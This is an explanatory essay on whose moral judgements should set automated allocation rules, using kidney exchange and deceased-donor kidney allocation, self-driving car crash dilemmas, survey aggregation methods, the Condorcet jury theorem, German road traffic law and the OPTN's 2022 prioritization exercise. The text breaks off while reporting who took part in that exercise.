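# Whose Moral Judgements Should an Automated Allocation Rule Follow? Kidney Allocation and Self-Driving Car Dilemmas

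## Kidney matching, crash dilemmas and the terms used to describe them

An allocation rule is a procedure, usually a scoring formula, for deciding who receives a scarce good or bears an unavoidable harm. Transplant agencies use such rules to distribute organs, and researchers have proposed them for self-driving cars that cannot avoid hitting someone. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how much weight to give a patient's age or a pedestrian's jaywalking, and people disagree about both.

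One proposal is to ask people for their moral judgements and build these into the rule. A moral judgement is a person's view of what ought to be done, as distinct from what would benefit that person. People have standing if their judgements count in setting the rule. Standing could go to every adult in a country, only to patients and their doctors, or, as often happens in practice, to whoever took an online survey.

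### How a kidney exchange works

Nearly 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and fewer than 7,000 living people donate one each year, according to a US health department release reproduced by the economist Alvin Roth in *HHS Announces Winners of the 2026 Prize Challenge* (2026). Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but medically incompatible, often because of blood type. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors. *A Faster Deterministic Algorithm for Kidney Exchange via Representative Set* (2026) traces the idea to a 1986 paper by Rapaport. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and much of Europe now use computers to find the swaps.

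The computer starts from a compatibility graph, a diagram in which each point represents a patient and their donor. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows, called a cycle, represents a possible swap in which every donor in the loop gives a kidney and every patient in the loop gets one. A matching is a set of cycles that share no pairs, since no donor can give twice.

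Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, illustrates this with three pairs:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | A |

Pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both, because patients 1 and 3 each need a type B kidney and only donor 2 is offering one. So there are two possible matchings, and each treats patient 2 and one other patient. The aim of treating as many people as possible therefore doesn't determine whether donor 2's kidney should go to patient 1 or patient 3.

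Real pools are much larger, and exchanges usually cap a cycle at two, three or four pairs. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues explain in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that the transplants in a cycle have to happen at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Many exchanges also use chains, which begin with an altruist who donates a kidney without asking for one in return. The first recipient's donor then gives to a second patient, and so on.

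The computer then has to solve an optimisation problem. Each possible transplant is assigned a number, and the value of a cycle or chain is the sum of the numbers in it. The computer picks the collection of cycles and chains with the highest total value in which no pair appears more than once. If every transplant counts as 1, the highest total is the largest possible number of transplants. This total is hard to compute once cycles of three or more are allowed, so exchanges rely on specialised software.

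### Breaking ties

When every transplant counts as 1, Freedman's two matchings score the same, and the software picks one arbitrarily. Another option is a deliberate lottery. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) describes a line of work, begun by Roth and co-authors, on lotteries over all the largest matchings. These lotteries first maximize the lowest chance of a transplant that any patient has, then the next lowest, and so on. In the three-pair case, this means a coin toss between patients 1 and 3.

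The third option, which brings in moral judgements, is to consider who the patients are. Freedman and her co-authors ran the computer twice. The first run counts every transplant as 1 and records the largest number of patients the pool can treat. The second run finds the set of transplants with the highest total score that still treats at least that many patients. Each transplant's score depends on the recipient's age, drinking and general health. If patient 1 is 30 and patient 3 is 70, and younger patients score higher, patient 1 gets the kidney. The scores came from a survey whose respondents compared only one patient with one other, never two patients of one kind with three of another. Freedman and her co-authors thought it wrong to let the scores override the number of people treated.

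Ties are common enough that, in simulations of five years of daily matching, the scores changed which pairs were matched, while the overall share matched stayed at about 62 per cent. The scores mostly affected pairs that are hard to match, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Other pairs usually had enough possible swaps that priority made little difference.

The US national programme gives less strict priority to the number of transplants. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the country's transplant rules. Its October 2024 rules give every match 100 base points plus extras, and the programme selects the set of exchanges with the most points in total. A candidate who was under 18 at registration adds 100 points, a past organ donor adds 150, and a patient whose antibodies rule out practically every donor adds 2,000. Without other extras, a two-way swap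 that includes such a patient scores 2,200 and a three-way swap without one scores 300, so if the two conflict, the programme prefers the swap that treats fewer people. That may well be right, since compatible donors for such patients are so rare, but the choice of points is still a moral one.

### Kidneys from people who have died

Most of the 100,000 are waiting for a kidney from a stranger. Deceased-donor allocation is the ranking of waiting-list patients for a kidney from someone who has died, and it involves no pairs or cycles. When a kidney becomes available, the computer produces an ordered list, and the hospital of the patient at the top gets the first offer.

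In the United States, patients are ranked first by class and then, within most classes, by points. In some classes, medical urgency comes before points. Patients earn one point per year of waiting, counted daily, and two points for a full match with the donor on a group of tissue markers called HLA-DR. A patient who has waited four years and has a full match therefore gets 6 points. An otherwise identical patient in the same class who has waited five years without such a match gets 5 and ranks lower. Having once donated an organ is worth 4 points. HRSA's *Policies*, the federal log of changes to these rules, lists no amendment to the kidney points between October 2024 and November 2025.

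Age already affects who is offered some kidneys. OPTN's *Learn about EPTS* describes a score for how long an adult is likely to live after a transplant, based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. The 20% of candidates with the best scores get the first offers of the 20% of kidneys with the best quality ratings. A higher total in the formula means a shorter expected survival. For a patient without diabetes, each year of age past 25 adds 0.047 to the total, so age adds about 0.24 for a 30-year-old and about 2.12 for a 70-year-old.

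Moral judgements can have much more influence on a kidney waiting list than in a kidney exchange. In an exchange of the kind Freedman and her co-authors propose, a view about age matters only when two matchings treat the same number of people. A waiting list always ranks patients, and every number in the formula can move a patient up or down each time a kidney arrives. Evidence about how people want ties broken therefore does not automatically apply to a waiting list.

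### The crash dilemma

The second case comes from philosophy's trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards another victim. In the modern version, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it will kill one group or another. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the car can stay on course and hit a wall, killing its three passengers, one of them a young girl. Or it can swerve and kill a male athlete and his dog, who are crossing on a red light.

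One proposal was to let the public's answers decide what a self-driving car should do in a crash dilemma, drawing on the Moral Machine, a website that has put such dilemmas to millions of people. The car would consult those answers only if every technical means of avoiding the crash had failed and the law gave no instruction. It is unclear how often this would happen. As a research tool, though, the crash dilemma has the same structure as the kidney tie. There are two options, somebody loses under each, and the choice can rest only on the features of the people involved.

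### Scores and weights

In both cases researchers describe each option by its features and turn the features into a score. A feature's weight is the number that determines how much it counts towards the score. The rule multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest score.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney. Patient A is 30 and drinks heavily, patient B is 70 and drinks rarely, and neither has another major illness. In the table, 1 means the patient has the feature in that column and 0 means the patient does not. The example uses made-up weights of 3 for being 30, 1 for having no other major illness, and two alternative values for drinking rarely.

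| | Aged 30 | Drinks rarely | No other major illness | Score if drinking rarely counts for 2 | Score if it counts for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Patient B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A gets the kidney with the lower weight on drinking and B gets it with the higher one, though nothing about either patient has changed. The health column doesn't affect the result because both patients score the same on it. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't affect it either.

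The same method works for a crash, except that it scores outcomes instead of patients. Each death might count for −1, with a further penalty for killing someone who was crossing lawfully. If staying on course would kill two passengers and swerving would kill one lawful pedestrian, a penalty of 0.5 gives −2 for staying and −1.5 for swerving, so the car swerves. A penalty of 2 lowers the score for swerving to −3, so the car stays on course.

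Hardly anyone could state their own weights if asked, so researchers use pairwise comparisons, which are survey questions about which of two patients or outcomes should be chosen. They then find the weights that best fit the answers. People are not perfectly consistent, so the fitted model must allow for some noise. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), which fits weights on features such as "young", "old" and "doctor", the chance that a person picks an option rises smoothly with its lead in score over the other option. In the standard form of that curve, a lead of zero gives an even chance and a lead of one point gives a chance of about 73 per cent.

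A person's list of weights is called a preference vector. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses this format, describing a crash outcome by 24 numbers and scoring it with fitted weights. The format is a simplification. In a plain sum, heavy drinking lowers a 30-year-old's score by exactly as much as a 70-year-old's, so a respondent who thinks drinking should matter less in older people cannot express that.

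### Combining people's judgements

Aggregation means combining many people's judgements into one decision or rule, and the method can change the result. Suppose three respondents comparing patients A and B agree on the weights for age and illness but give drinking rarely weights of 1, 2 and 9. The first two would choose A and the third would choose B, so A wins a vote by two to one. Averaging their weights instead gives drinking rarely a weight of 4, and B wins, as the last column of the table shows. This happens because the third respondent's large weight raises the average. Scaling each person's preference vector to the same overall length before averaging makes A win again.

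A random dictatorship is a rule that draws one respondent at random and follows that person's judgement. With these three respondents, it would choose A two times in three. Its appeal is that the third respondent sometimes gets her way and can expect a proportional share. A group that makes up a given fraction of respondents has a proportional share when it gets its way in about that fraction of disputed decisions, meaning those on which respondents disagree.

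Researchers can compare how well different rules suit people by using average rank, the mean position of the chosen option in people's orderings, where 1 is best. Two respondents rank A first and one ranks it second, so choosing A gives an average rank of 1.33, while choosing B gives 1.67. Freedman's study has eight kinds of patient, so ranks run from 1 to 8. A rule can have a good average rank and still repeatedly disfavour the same people. For example, a rule that always chose A would have the better average rank but would never give the third respondent their first choice.

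### Two kinds of minority

"Minority" has two meanings in these debates, and a person can easily belong to one kind of minority without belonging to the other. An opinion minority consists of people whose moral judgements differ from those of most respondents. An affected minority consists of people whom the rule treats worse because of a feature they have, such as being old or a heavy drinker.

Suppose most respondents want younger patients to come first, and the rule follows their view. A 70-year-old on the waiting list belongs to the affected minority. But he may agree with the rule, perhaps because he has already had the years that younger patients stand to lose, and he would then be in the opinion majority. A healthy 25-year-old who thinks age should not matter is in the opinion minority, though the rule would favour her if she needed a kidney.

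Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, define their minority by opinion, as a group smaller than half the population whose members share a preference vector that differs from everyone else's. They also call this group "disadvantaged" and write of giving voice to disadvantaged communities, which fits only if the people who disagree with the rule are also the people it harms. That is sometimes the case, but suppose a fifth of respondents would penalise heavy drinkers more severely than the majority does. Giving that minority influence in proportion to its size would leave heavy drinkers with fewer kidneys than majority rule would.

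## Deciding whether public judgements should set the rule

Before anyone works out how to share influence between a majority and a minority, there has to be a reason for giving either of them influence. The usual argument runs like this:

1. No ethical theory commands general agreement.
2. The software has to decide anyway.
3. People who live under a rule have a claim to shape it.
4. So the moral judgements of those people should set the rule.

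### The argument from moral disagreement

Noothigattu and colleagues begin with the first premise. They call the lack of formally stated, true ethical principles arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and they ask how society could agree on such principles when ethicists cannot. They propose aggregating people's opinions on the dilemmas themselves instead of relying on principles.

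The premise is true of whole theories but overstated for particular cases. Persad (2017), in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*, points out that rival ethical approaches agree on a great deal, such as that we should avoid killing innocent people. He thinks it is reasonable to argue over how much priority very young children should get, but not to give younger patients no priority at all or to sell organs to the highest bidder. If he is right, reasonable disagreement has limits, and the public's answers might settle the questions that fall within them.

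The second premise is hard to dispute. In the three-pair exchange, donor 2's kidney goes to patient 1 or patient 3 whatever anyone believes about ethics. But a coin toss would also decide between them, and it gives both patients the same chance. Anyone who wants public judgements to break the tie therefore has to explain why they would do better than a coin. That is easier when one patient would gain many more years of life than when the patients differ only in how much they drink.

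The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because the first two would equally support leaving the weights to doctors. According to The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, an expert committee chose the weights for an exchange programme at the United Network for Organ Sharing, a US non-profit. Persad sees little reason to defer to doctors on this. They know which drugs prevent organ rejection, but how society should share out organs is a question of values, and medicine encourages doctors to put their own patients first.

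That removes the experts' special claim but doesn't give the public one. The third premise does, but it is an ethical principle that some philosophers reject. Perfectionists, as Persad calls them, think officials should do what is morally correct even when the public reasonably disagrees. So the argument can't be neutral between ethical views. But it requires much less than a complete ethical theory, and people who disagree about whether age or drinking should count may well agree on a fair way to decide.

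Few people argue that public judgements alone should set the rule. John Dickerson, a computer scientist who worked on the kidney study with Freedman, told The Outline that he didn't think anyone on the team wanted to crowdsource organ allocation completely.

### Evidence or votes

Survey responses can be treated as evidence or as votes. Treating them as evidence, like witness statements, assumes that there is a right answer about who should get the kidney, that people have some ability to see it, and that many responses together are a guide to it. A vote counts because the person is entitled to a say, whether or not she is right.

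Both ideas appear in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, an early paper on building morality into machines. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggest letting models of different people's values vote on the options. They also suggest that combining people's views may produce something morally better than any one person's view, which makes sense only if those views are evidence about what is morally right.

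The readings differ on whose answers should count for more. If answers are evidence, better judges deserve more weight. Suppose two options start out equally likely to be right, and each respondent independently picks the right one with a known probability p. The most accurate rule then weights each respondent by ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better judge outweighs five of the weaker ones who disagree with her, but not six. Someone who is right half the time gets zero. Someone who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so the rule should treat his support for one patient as evidence for the other.

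No election works like that. If answers are votes, everyone gets an equal say, however poor their judgement. Equal say also has the advantage of not requiring a measure of moral reliability, which nobody has. To estimate p, researchers would need a set of moral questions whose answers they already knew. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) makes this point about professional ethicists, arguing that nobody can test whether their intuitions tend to be right without first identifying the right principles in some other way. Inconsistency is an indirect sign of unreliability. A respondent who favours patient A on Monday and patient B on Tuesday was wrong on one of the days, unless he thinks their claims are equal. But consistency is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can apply bigoted views consistently.

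The voting interpretation has its own requirements, since voters normally know that they are deciding something and someone has settled beforehand who can vote. The respondents in the kidney study were doing small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. The Moral Machine's creators built it to find out how people make ethical decisions about cars, and Noothigattu and colleagues realised only later that its data could be used to automate those decisions. Treating the answers as votes gives them an authority that the respondents probably never intended.

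### Whether individual mistakes wash out

Conitzer and colleagues respond to the worry that a machine trained on human judgements could never be morally better than humans. They argue that it might be, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate," but they offer no data to support this. Their argument treats people's answers as evidence of the right answer, since people can only make mistakes about a question that has one. This fits a little awkwardly with the argument from moral disagreement, but the two are compatible, because a question may have a right answer that nobody can prove to everyone else's satisfaction.

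The mathematics behind the idea is the Condorcet jury theorem. An odd number n of judges choose between two options, one of which is right. Each judge is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is the chance that more than half of the judges are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, slightly more often than one judge alone. Larger groups do much better, provided that the individuals are right more often than not:

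| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | If 50% | If 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

If each of 101 judges has a 60% chance of being right, about 61 will be right on average, and the number typically varies by about 5 either way. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer judges are right, which rarely happens. If each judge instead has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is almost always wrong.

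In a very large sample, even a slight tendency for individuals to judge rightly or wrongly can almost settle whether the majority is right. Noothigattu and colleagues had answers from 1.3 million people. If that many people judged the same dilemma independently and each was right 50.1% of the time, the majority would be right about 99 times in 100. If each was right 49.9% of the time, it would be right about 1 time in 100. The size of the sample is therefore a reason to trust the verdict only if there is separate reason to think that individuals tend to judge rightly. Persad gives American slavery as an example of a case where they did not, since it is plausible that people then believed slaves should not receive scarce medical resources.

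The assumption of independence is just as problematic. Persad notes that it is often false in practice. People pick up moral views from the same families, churches and newspapers, and they share some of the same dislikes. Some theorists argue, though, that the theorem can still hold when people influence each other to some extent.

Suppose that in three quarters of kidney disputes each respondent is right 70% of the time. In the remaining quarter, one of the patients is a heavy drinker, and a shared dislike of drinkers means each respondent is right only 30% of the time. Averaged over all disputes, respondents are right 60% of the time, as in the table. But a majority vote of 101 respondents is right nearly always in the first group of cases and almost never in the second, so it is right about 75% of the time instead of 98%. Recruiting more respondents won't help, and every drinker who wrongly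 loses out does so because of the same shared dislike.

The wording of a survey can also bias its results. Conitzer and colleagues observe that two descriptions of the same dilemma can produce consistently different answers. If every respondent reads the same description, any bias from its wording shifts answers in the same direction, so averaging them does not remove it.

They also mention that a learning algorithm may overrule some of the answers it learned from. If a respondent favours the younger patient in 39 comparisons and the older one in the fortieth, a fitted model may well treat the odd answer as noise. But if he penalises heavy drinkers in all 40, the model will learn to do the same. Their claim is sound for idiosyncratic mistakes, but the algorithm offers no protection against prejudices that many respondents share.

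### From what people prefer to what is right

Kim and colleagues object on logical grounds to basing such rules on public judgements. A survey shows what people believe or prefer, but facts alone cannot establish what a machine ought to do, just as "few people are honest" does not imply that dishonesty is ethical. They accept the Moral Machine's data as a summary of a culture's preferences, but warn that designers who want a moral car will be tempted to treat that summary as a guide to morality. The word "utility" adds to the temptation, because in the fitted models it means only how strongly people favour an outcome, whereas for a utilitarian philosopher it means something good in itself, such as happiness.

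Persad has a related argument against equating what is right with what is popular. Respondents who are asked how a society should share out medical resources think about the question rather than look up what other respondents said. If that is the proper way to answer it, it would be strange to replace it with a count of their answers.

One reply is to add the missing ethical premise, for example that machines ought to reflect the preferences people actually have. Kim and colleagues reasonably reject this premise because people cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery. It is easier to defend the more modest premise that, where several options are morally permissible, the people who will live under the rule should choose between them by a fair procedure. An election result is also only a fact, but the winner takes office because a constitution makes the result binding, even on people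 who think the majority was wrong.

So the objection most weakens the case for using survey answers as evidence, because that case needs a premise about how accurate people's moral judgements are, which nobody can check. If the answers are treated as votes, the missing premise is about fairness, and people can argue about that directly.

Kim and colleagues would prefer to begin with principles. They propose three, covering generalisation, utility and respect for autonomy, and derive from them conditions that an action must meet to be right. These conditions can rule out some options and still leave more than one. It is at least unclear whether a kidney exchange could use them to decide if a 30-year-old heavy drinker should come before a 70-year-old who rarely drinks. If both choices meet the conditions, the exchange needs another way to choose between them.

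### Filtering out prejudice

If a culture places less value on the lives of an ethnic minority, a car programmed to follow that culture's preferences would also give their lives less weight. Designers might answer that their scenarios never mention ethnicity, but Kim and colleagues think this makes matters worse. Leaving ethnicity out is an ethical choice, so the designers have not really deferred to the public, and they have not examined the preferences they kept. The resulting rule is neither an accurate picture of the culture nor ethically justified.

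The best response is probably to admit that the filter is an ethical choice and then defend it. In the medical case, Persad argues that ranking patients by race, gender, national origin or religion does nothing to increase the benefit from scarce resources, entrenches social divisions and threatens people's equality as citizens.

It is less clear who should apply the filter. Freedman and her co-authors first asked respondents which features were acceptable grounds for priority. The Outline reports that most respondents ruled out race, and that they disagreed so much about whether to consider a patient's dependants that the team left that feature out. This arrangement is attractive because the public limits its own influence. But it excludes only prejudices that most people reject, so if most respondents had thought race relevant, the procedure would have allowed it.

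Filtering by feature is also crude, because people can have good and bad reasons for the same answer. One respondent passes over the heavy drinker because she expects the transplant to fail. Another thinks he brought his illness on himself, and a third finds drunks repellent. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher on the kidney project, told The Outline that with enough respondents the method could reveal whether people were weighing fault. It might offer hints, for instance if respondents penalised drinking much more than an equally dangerous condition that was nobody's fault. But a pairwise comparison records only the choice, so these three respondents would look identical.

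Persad therefore wants researchers to collect reasons as well as answers. His example is a 1981 study by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who based most of a book about economic fairness on interviews with 28 people. A researcher with transcripts like hers could discard the third respondent's answer and keep the first. But interviews gather judgements much more slowly than a website does, and 28 people are too few to show how common each reason is.

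### What public preferences can contribute

Persad denies that surveys reveal what is right, but he finds several other uses for them. Philosophers can use them to learn which beliefs are popular or divisive, and so most need examining. Drawing on the jury theorem, he argues that when most people reject a position, its defenders should re-examine it, though they may still be right. The reasons people give can also suggest arguments that experts have missed.

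Persad gives public attitudes a larger role once a policy is ready to put into practice. If a hospital refuses transplants to everyone with a certain disease because their prospects are poor, the patients' families may protest strongly enough to make the whole policy less effective, and a second-best policy may be the only achievable one. John Rawls's idea of public reason also requires officials to justify basic decisions with reasons that they can expect others to reasonably accept. An official who took this view couldn't simply ignore a reasonable and popular alternative to her own policy. Persad thinks neither consideration settles the matter, because a morally flawed rule may still be worse than a better one that is difficult to introduce.

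Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane propose a middle way called collective reflective equilibrium. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, a person checks her intuitions about particular cases against each other and against general principles, then revises whichever intuitions or principles seem less secure until they all fit together. The philosopher Frances Kamm, whom Persad quotes, thinks that one person examining her own judgements this way accomplishes much more than a survey. The collective version starts with the public's judgements instead. Savulescu and his co-authors use the Moral Machine data as an example. They test the public's preferences against competing ethical principles, keep some as an input to policy and set others aside. They would give public attitudes more influence where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists largely agree.

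Suppose a survey on kidney allocation finds that people favour younger patients, penalise heavy drinkers and slightly favour women. The rule might keep the preference for younger patients, because Persad defends two principles that support it, saving more years of life and helping those who would otherwise die early. It would drop the preference for women, which has no comparable support. The penalty for drinking has to be split. The part that reflects a higher risk of transplant failure may stay, but the part that expresses blame needs an argument that past conduct should lower a patient's priority. The people running the process might still use the survey to decide how much priority to give younger patients.

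The weakness of this process is that the result depends on who runs it. Two committees could start with the same survey, weigh the principles differently and reach different rules, and both could claim to have listened to the public. This is tolerable if the survey answers are treated as evidence, since researchers always have to decide which data to trust. But if the answers are votes, a committee that discards some of them afterwards is overruling the voters. It would be fairer to announce before the vote which preferences will be excluded, as a constitution sets out in advance which basic rights a majority cannot override.

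### What the law takes off the ballot

Germany has made some exclusions of this kind for cars. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The transport ministry (BMVI) report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution) in an unavoidable accident. Commission member Christoph Lütge explains in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that this is because human dignity is inviolable.

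The commission's position on numbers is less clear. It forbids offsetting victims against one another but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Perhaps it is distinguishing a policy set in advance, which lowers everyone's risk, from a calculation at the moment of the crash that singles out a victim. The commission also doubts that anyone could program an ethically unquestionable choice between one life and another.

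In 2021 Germany put the ban on personal features into its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). In the text published by the federal justice ministry, which includes amendments up to 12 May 2026, section 1e requires an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority among the interests at stake. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weight those lives by personal characteristics. The clause does not mention how many lives are at risk on each side.

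In the earlier crash dilemma, with three passengers in the car and an athlete and his dog on the crossing, this would exclude the young girl's age and the athlete's sex and fitness, and the dog could not count against a person. The remaining considerations would be the number of lives, three against one, and the athlete's crossing on red. It is not obvious that crossing on red counts as a personal characteristic, since it is something he did.

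The German clause doesn't fit neatly into the sequence Noothigattu and colleagues proposed, in which the law applies first and the vote second. The clause allows either outcome but forbids choosing on certain grounds, so for the vote to be lawful, voters would have to ignore features that people were asked to consider in the Moral Machine.

The ban has had little practical effect so far, because it applies only to vehicles that drive themselves within officially approved areas. In *Autonomes Fahren* (May 2026), the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) found that such vehicles were not yet in use in significant numbers, though many cities were running trials in public transport.

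At European level there is advice but no equivalent ban. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), written by independent experts for the European Commission, makes 20 recommendations, which the Commission says rest on principles in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It discusses dilemmas together with road safety and risk in general. The Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, disability and age, so a rule based on a public preference for sparing the young would face objections at European level too.

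American organ allocation law already lets age affect who is offered the best kidneys first, but a German self-driving car may not consider age. Persad would call an allocation system seriously deficient if it gave the young no priority. Counting age for kidneys but not for cars may be consistent, because a car that swerves towards an older pedestrian kills someone who was otherwise safe, whereas a patient who doesn't get a kidney dies of the disease he already had. Many people think that difference matters morally, though strict consequentialists do not.

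eCFR's *Allocation of organs*, as current in June 2026, sets out the federal rule for organs from deceased donors. Allocation must be equitable, based on sound medical judgement, and aimed at making the best use of donated organs, avoiding futile transplants and promoting patients' access to transplantation. A patient's place of residence may count only as far as needed to meet these requirements. Priority rankings should use objective and measurable medical criteria "to the extent possible".

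That last phrase leaves some room for moral judgements. The four points that a past organ donor receives on the kidney waiting list look more like a reward for generosity than a medical criterion. A penalty for heavy drinkers could count as a medical judgement if drinking made transplants fail more often. A penalty based on a majority's view that drinkers deserve their illness would be much harder to fit under that phrase.

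The law also gives the public a part in making the rules. The transplant statute, as quoted in the Federal Register (1994), requires the national network to set medical criteria for allocating organs and to let members of the public comment on them. People can give reasons in a comment, which they cannot do in a pairwise comparison, but this requirement does not oblige anyone to count comments as votes. The network has since gone further by asking people to weigh the goals of kidney allocation against each other.

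## Choosing whose judgements to collect

Before an agency asks people for their moral judgements, it has to decide which people to ask. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argues that for any AI system meant to follow society's values, someone has to decide who counts as society before anyone can measure or combine those values, and that there is no neutral default. Even asking "everyone" involves a choice, because that could mean the adults of one country, all living people, or future generations as well. Using an open website is also a choice, because it collects answers only from people who have internet access and spare time and care enough about the subject to respond.

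### Candidates for standing

Members of the public supply most transplanted kidneys when they die, help pay for transplants and may one day need one. These are good reasons to ask for their judgements, but most know little about kidney disease. *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* (Clark, Leech and colleagues, 2012) reports a British survey that left out the public, partly because they may lack personal experience of the illness. Someone who has never met a dialysis patient may badly misjudge what five more years of waiting involves.

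Patients know what the wait is like, and the rule can determine whether they live. They also know which features would help them. In an American exercise described below, one respondent argued for giving priority to patients who are hard to match and added, "I should know as I am one of those". She may well be right, but her answer mixes a moral judgement with her own interest. Patient surveys also tend to miss people whose doctors never referred them for a transplant, although the rule affects them too.

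Clinicians can predict which transplants will last, but they have their own interests. If regulators judge a hospital by its survival figures, its surgeons have a reason to favour patients who will do well. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that new allocation policies should account for strategic behaviour by all the groups involved. Bioethics Today's *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making* adds that transplant allocation needs to match what patients and the public think is fair, and that professionals' judgements only sometimes match it.

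Donors and their families have a claim to be consulted because there would be no kidneys to allocate without them. They may favour other donors, though donors' claim to priority rests partly on a promise. One living donor told the American network that she had been assured she would move to the top of the list if she ever needed a kidney, and that lowering her priority would be bad faith.

For self-driving cars, the people at risk are road users, including pedestrians who never chose to share the street with these cars. Each group is biased towards itself. Children use the roads every day but rarely answer surveys. Car buyers also have some claim to be consulted, since the cars cannot benefit anyone unless people buy them, but a person may answer differently as a buyer than as a citizen.

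National borders cause fewer problems for kidney allocation than for self-driving cars. A national waiting list serves a fairly clear community, although residents who aren't citizens also donate and wait. A car that followed each country's preferences might spare a different person after crossing a border. If it followed a worldwide average, Germans would get a rule based partly on features that their law forbids it to use. A worldwide sample would also miss many people who lack internet access but are still exposed to traffic.

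### How the American network asked its community

The OPTN wants to stop sorting kidney patients into classes and instead rank them by a single weighted sum of ratings, with one rating for each feature. It calls this approach continuous distribution. A patient could then outrank someone who now comes first only because of their class.

To help set the weights, the network ran an online exercise from 27 January to 23 March 2022. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the results. Participants compared eight kinds of patient, two at a time, making 28 comparisons. They were to imagine two patients identical except for the features in question, and to rate the preferred one from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important).

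The network turned these ratings into weights using Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Suppose a respondent compares three of the patients. She rates a medically urgent patient 2 against one who has waited a long time and 4 against one who lives near the donor hospital. She rates the long-waiting patient 4 against the nearby one. Each number in the table is the importance of the row's patient relative to the column's, so the numbers below the diagonal are the reciprocals of those above it.

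| | Urgent | Long wait | Nearby | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 55% |
| Long wait | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 34% |
| Nearby | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 | 11% |

Each row's geometric mean is the cube root of its three numbers multiplied together. Dividing each mean by their total, 3.66, gives the weights. Saaty's method instead uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights for three items and usually similar ones for more.

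Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency counts for twice as much as a long wait, and a long wait for four times as much as being nearby, urgency should count for eight times as much as being nearby, but she said four. AHP measures this with a consistency ratio, which compares her inconsistency with that of random answers. Hers is about 0.05, below the usual limit of 0.10.

The method gives people who exaggerate more influence than people who answer moderately, which is a weakness if respondents know that their answers will set the rule. If she had rated urgency 6 against a long wait and 9 against being nearby, urgency's weight would have risen from 55% to 76%. Her ranking would have been the same, and her answers would still have passed the consistency check.

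Larkin reports which patient the participants favoured in each of the 28 comparisons. The results contain no cycles and form a single order with one tie:

1. a medically urgent patient, who has no way left of getting dialysis
2. a patient who is extremely hard to match for biological reasons
3. a child and a past living donor, between whom responses were split
4. a patient likely to live long enough to make full use of a long-lasting kidney
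5. a patient who has waited 10 to 15 years
6. a liver recipient who then needs a kidney
7. a patient very near the donor hospital

Where clinical data could put two features on the same scale, the network used the data instead of value judgements. For example, it could compare a rare blood type with a high level of antibodies by how much each reduces the chance of finding a compatible kidney. This division is sensible, but the line between questions of data and questions of value isn't always clear. The kidney committee later decided that points for waiting should keep growing without limit because it thought this was fairest, and no data could have settled whether it was.

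### Who answered and how the groups differed

The exercise attracted 431 people. Of these, 65% were transplant hospital professionals, 11% were other transplant, medical or research professionals, 10% were patients, 8% were staff of organ procurement organisations, 6% were tissue-typing laboratory staff, and 1%, or about four people, were members of the general public or others. The patient category included family members, and most people in it were transplant recipients or recipients' relatives, so few participants were patients still waiting for a kidney.

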